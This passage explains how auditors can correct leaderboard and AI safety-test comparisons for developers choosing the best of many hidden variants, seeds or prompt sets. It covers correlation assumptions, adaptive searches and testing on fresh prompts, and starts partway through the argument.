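With 27 hidden variants, an auditor who used a correlation of 0.90 would require a lead of about 2.2 standard errors, but the right threshold for a correlation of 0.46 is about 2.7. The same mistake could happen with a safety score that gives equal weight to a set of 100 elaborate attacks and a set of 5,000 plain harmful requests. Most of the chance variation in that score would probably come from the attacks, so the auditor would need the correlation of the combined score instead of the correlation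 over all 5,100 prompts.

The correlation of 0.46 assumes that another version of MMLU would have different questions on the same 57 subjects. If the subjects could also change, MMLU would contribute most of the variance and the correlation would rise to 0.92. The auditor faces the same choice with safety prompts, where a new test might contain new wordings of the same requests or new kinds of harm. The auditor should use the same assumption for the correlation and the standard error.

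The correlation also depends on the training method. The median correlation for the combined score was 0.56 when Yang and Chen fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on example responses, and 0.81 when they trained it on preferences between pairs of responses. A developer's safety variants could resemble either group, so an outsider has little basis for assuming a high correlation.

### Hidden seeds, splits and safety runs

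Yang and Chen applied their method only to capability leaderboards. The extension to safety tests below is an inference from the method's assumptions, not a result they report.

Hidden reruns of a single model on the same prompts fit the formula well. All the runs have the same true unsafe-response rate, and in the earlier example of five such runs the correlation between them was about 0.56. An outsider can measure this correlation by running the released model several times, which isn't possible with private variants. But anyone who can do that would do better to publish the average of the new runs, so the curve would be useful mainly for a model that is no longer available.

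The correction changes slightly for hidden prompt sets. If a company runs both models on ten sets and publishes only the most flattering result, the rival's score also varies from set to set, so it can't be treated as fixed. The leads from separate sets are independent, so the threshold is the ordinary 2.57 standard errors. Two random sets of 400 prompts from a bank of 5,000 share only 32 on average, so treating them as independent is nearly correct. Hidden training and test splits are harder to correct for because each split changes the models as well as the items, so Bonferroni is the safer choice for them.

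When the search was over training seeds, the formula can support the claim that a company has produced a safer model than its rival's, but not that its training method is better.

The formula also applies if the company doesn't run every try. The proof covers any rule for choosing from a fixed list, including trying the seeds in order and stopping at the first good result. K is then the number of seeds the company was prepared to try. If it would have tried 50 but stopped at the fourth, the auditor should use 50.

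The fixed-list assumption fails when results influence what the company creates next. This often happens in safety training, where developers read the unsafe responses and train the next variant to avoid them. Yang and Chen explicitly exclude such searches from their guarantee. Assuming a larger K doesn't reliably fix the problem, since ten adaptive tries can involve over a thousand possible variants. Deleting prompts after seeing the results doesn't produce a fixed list of candidates either, so bounds on the missing results are more suitable. The formula also relies on the normal approximation, which is poor when unsafe responses are rare.

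Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask companies how many candidates they had and how they fixed the list before seeing any results. They warn that a declared number alone doesn't prove the company kept to such a list. When a company can't document its search, testing on prompts it has never seen is a better remedy, because the tester doesn't need to know K, the correlation or the order of the tries. Testing the winner and its rival on 400 new prompts, with five responses per prompt from each model, takes 4,000 responses.
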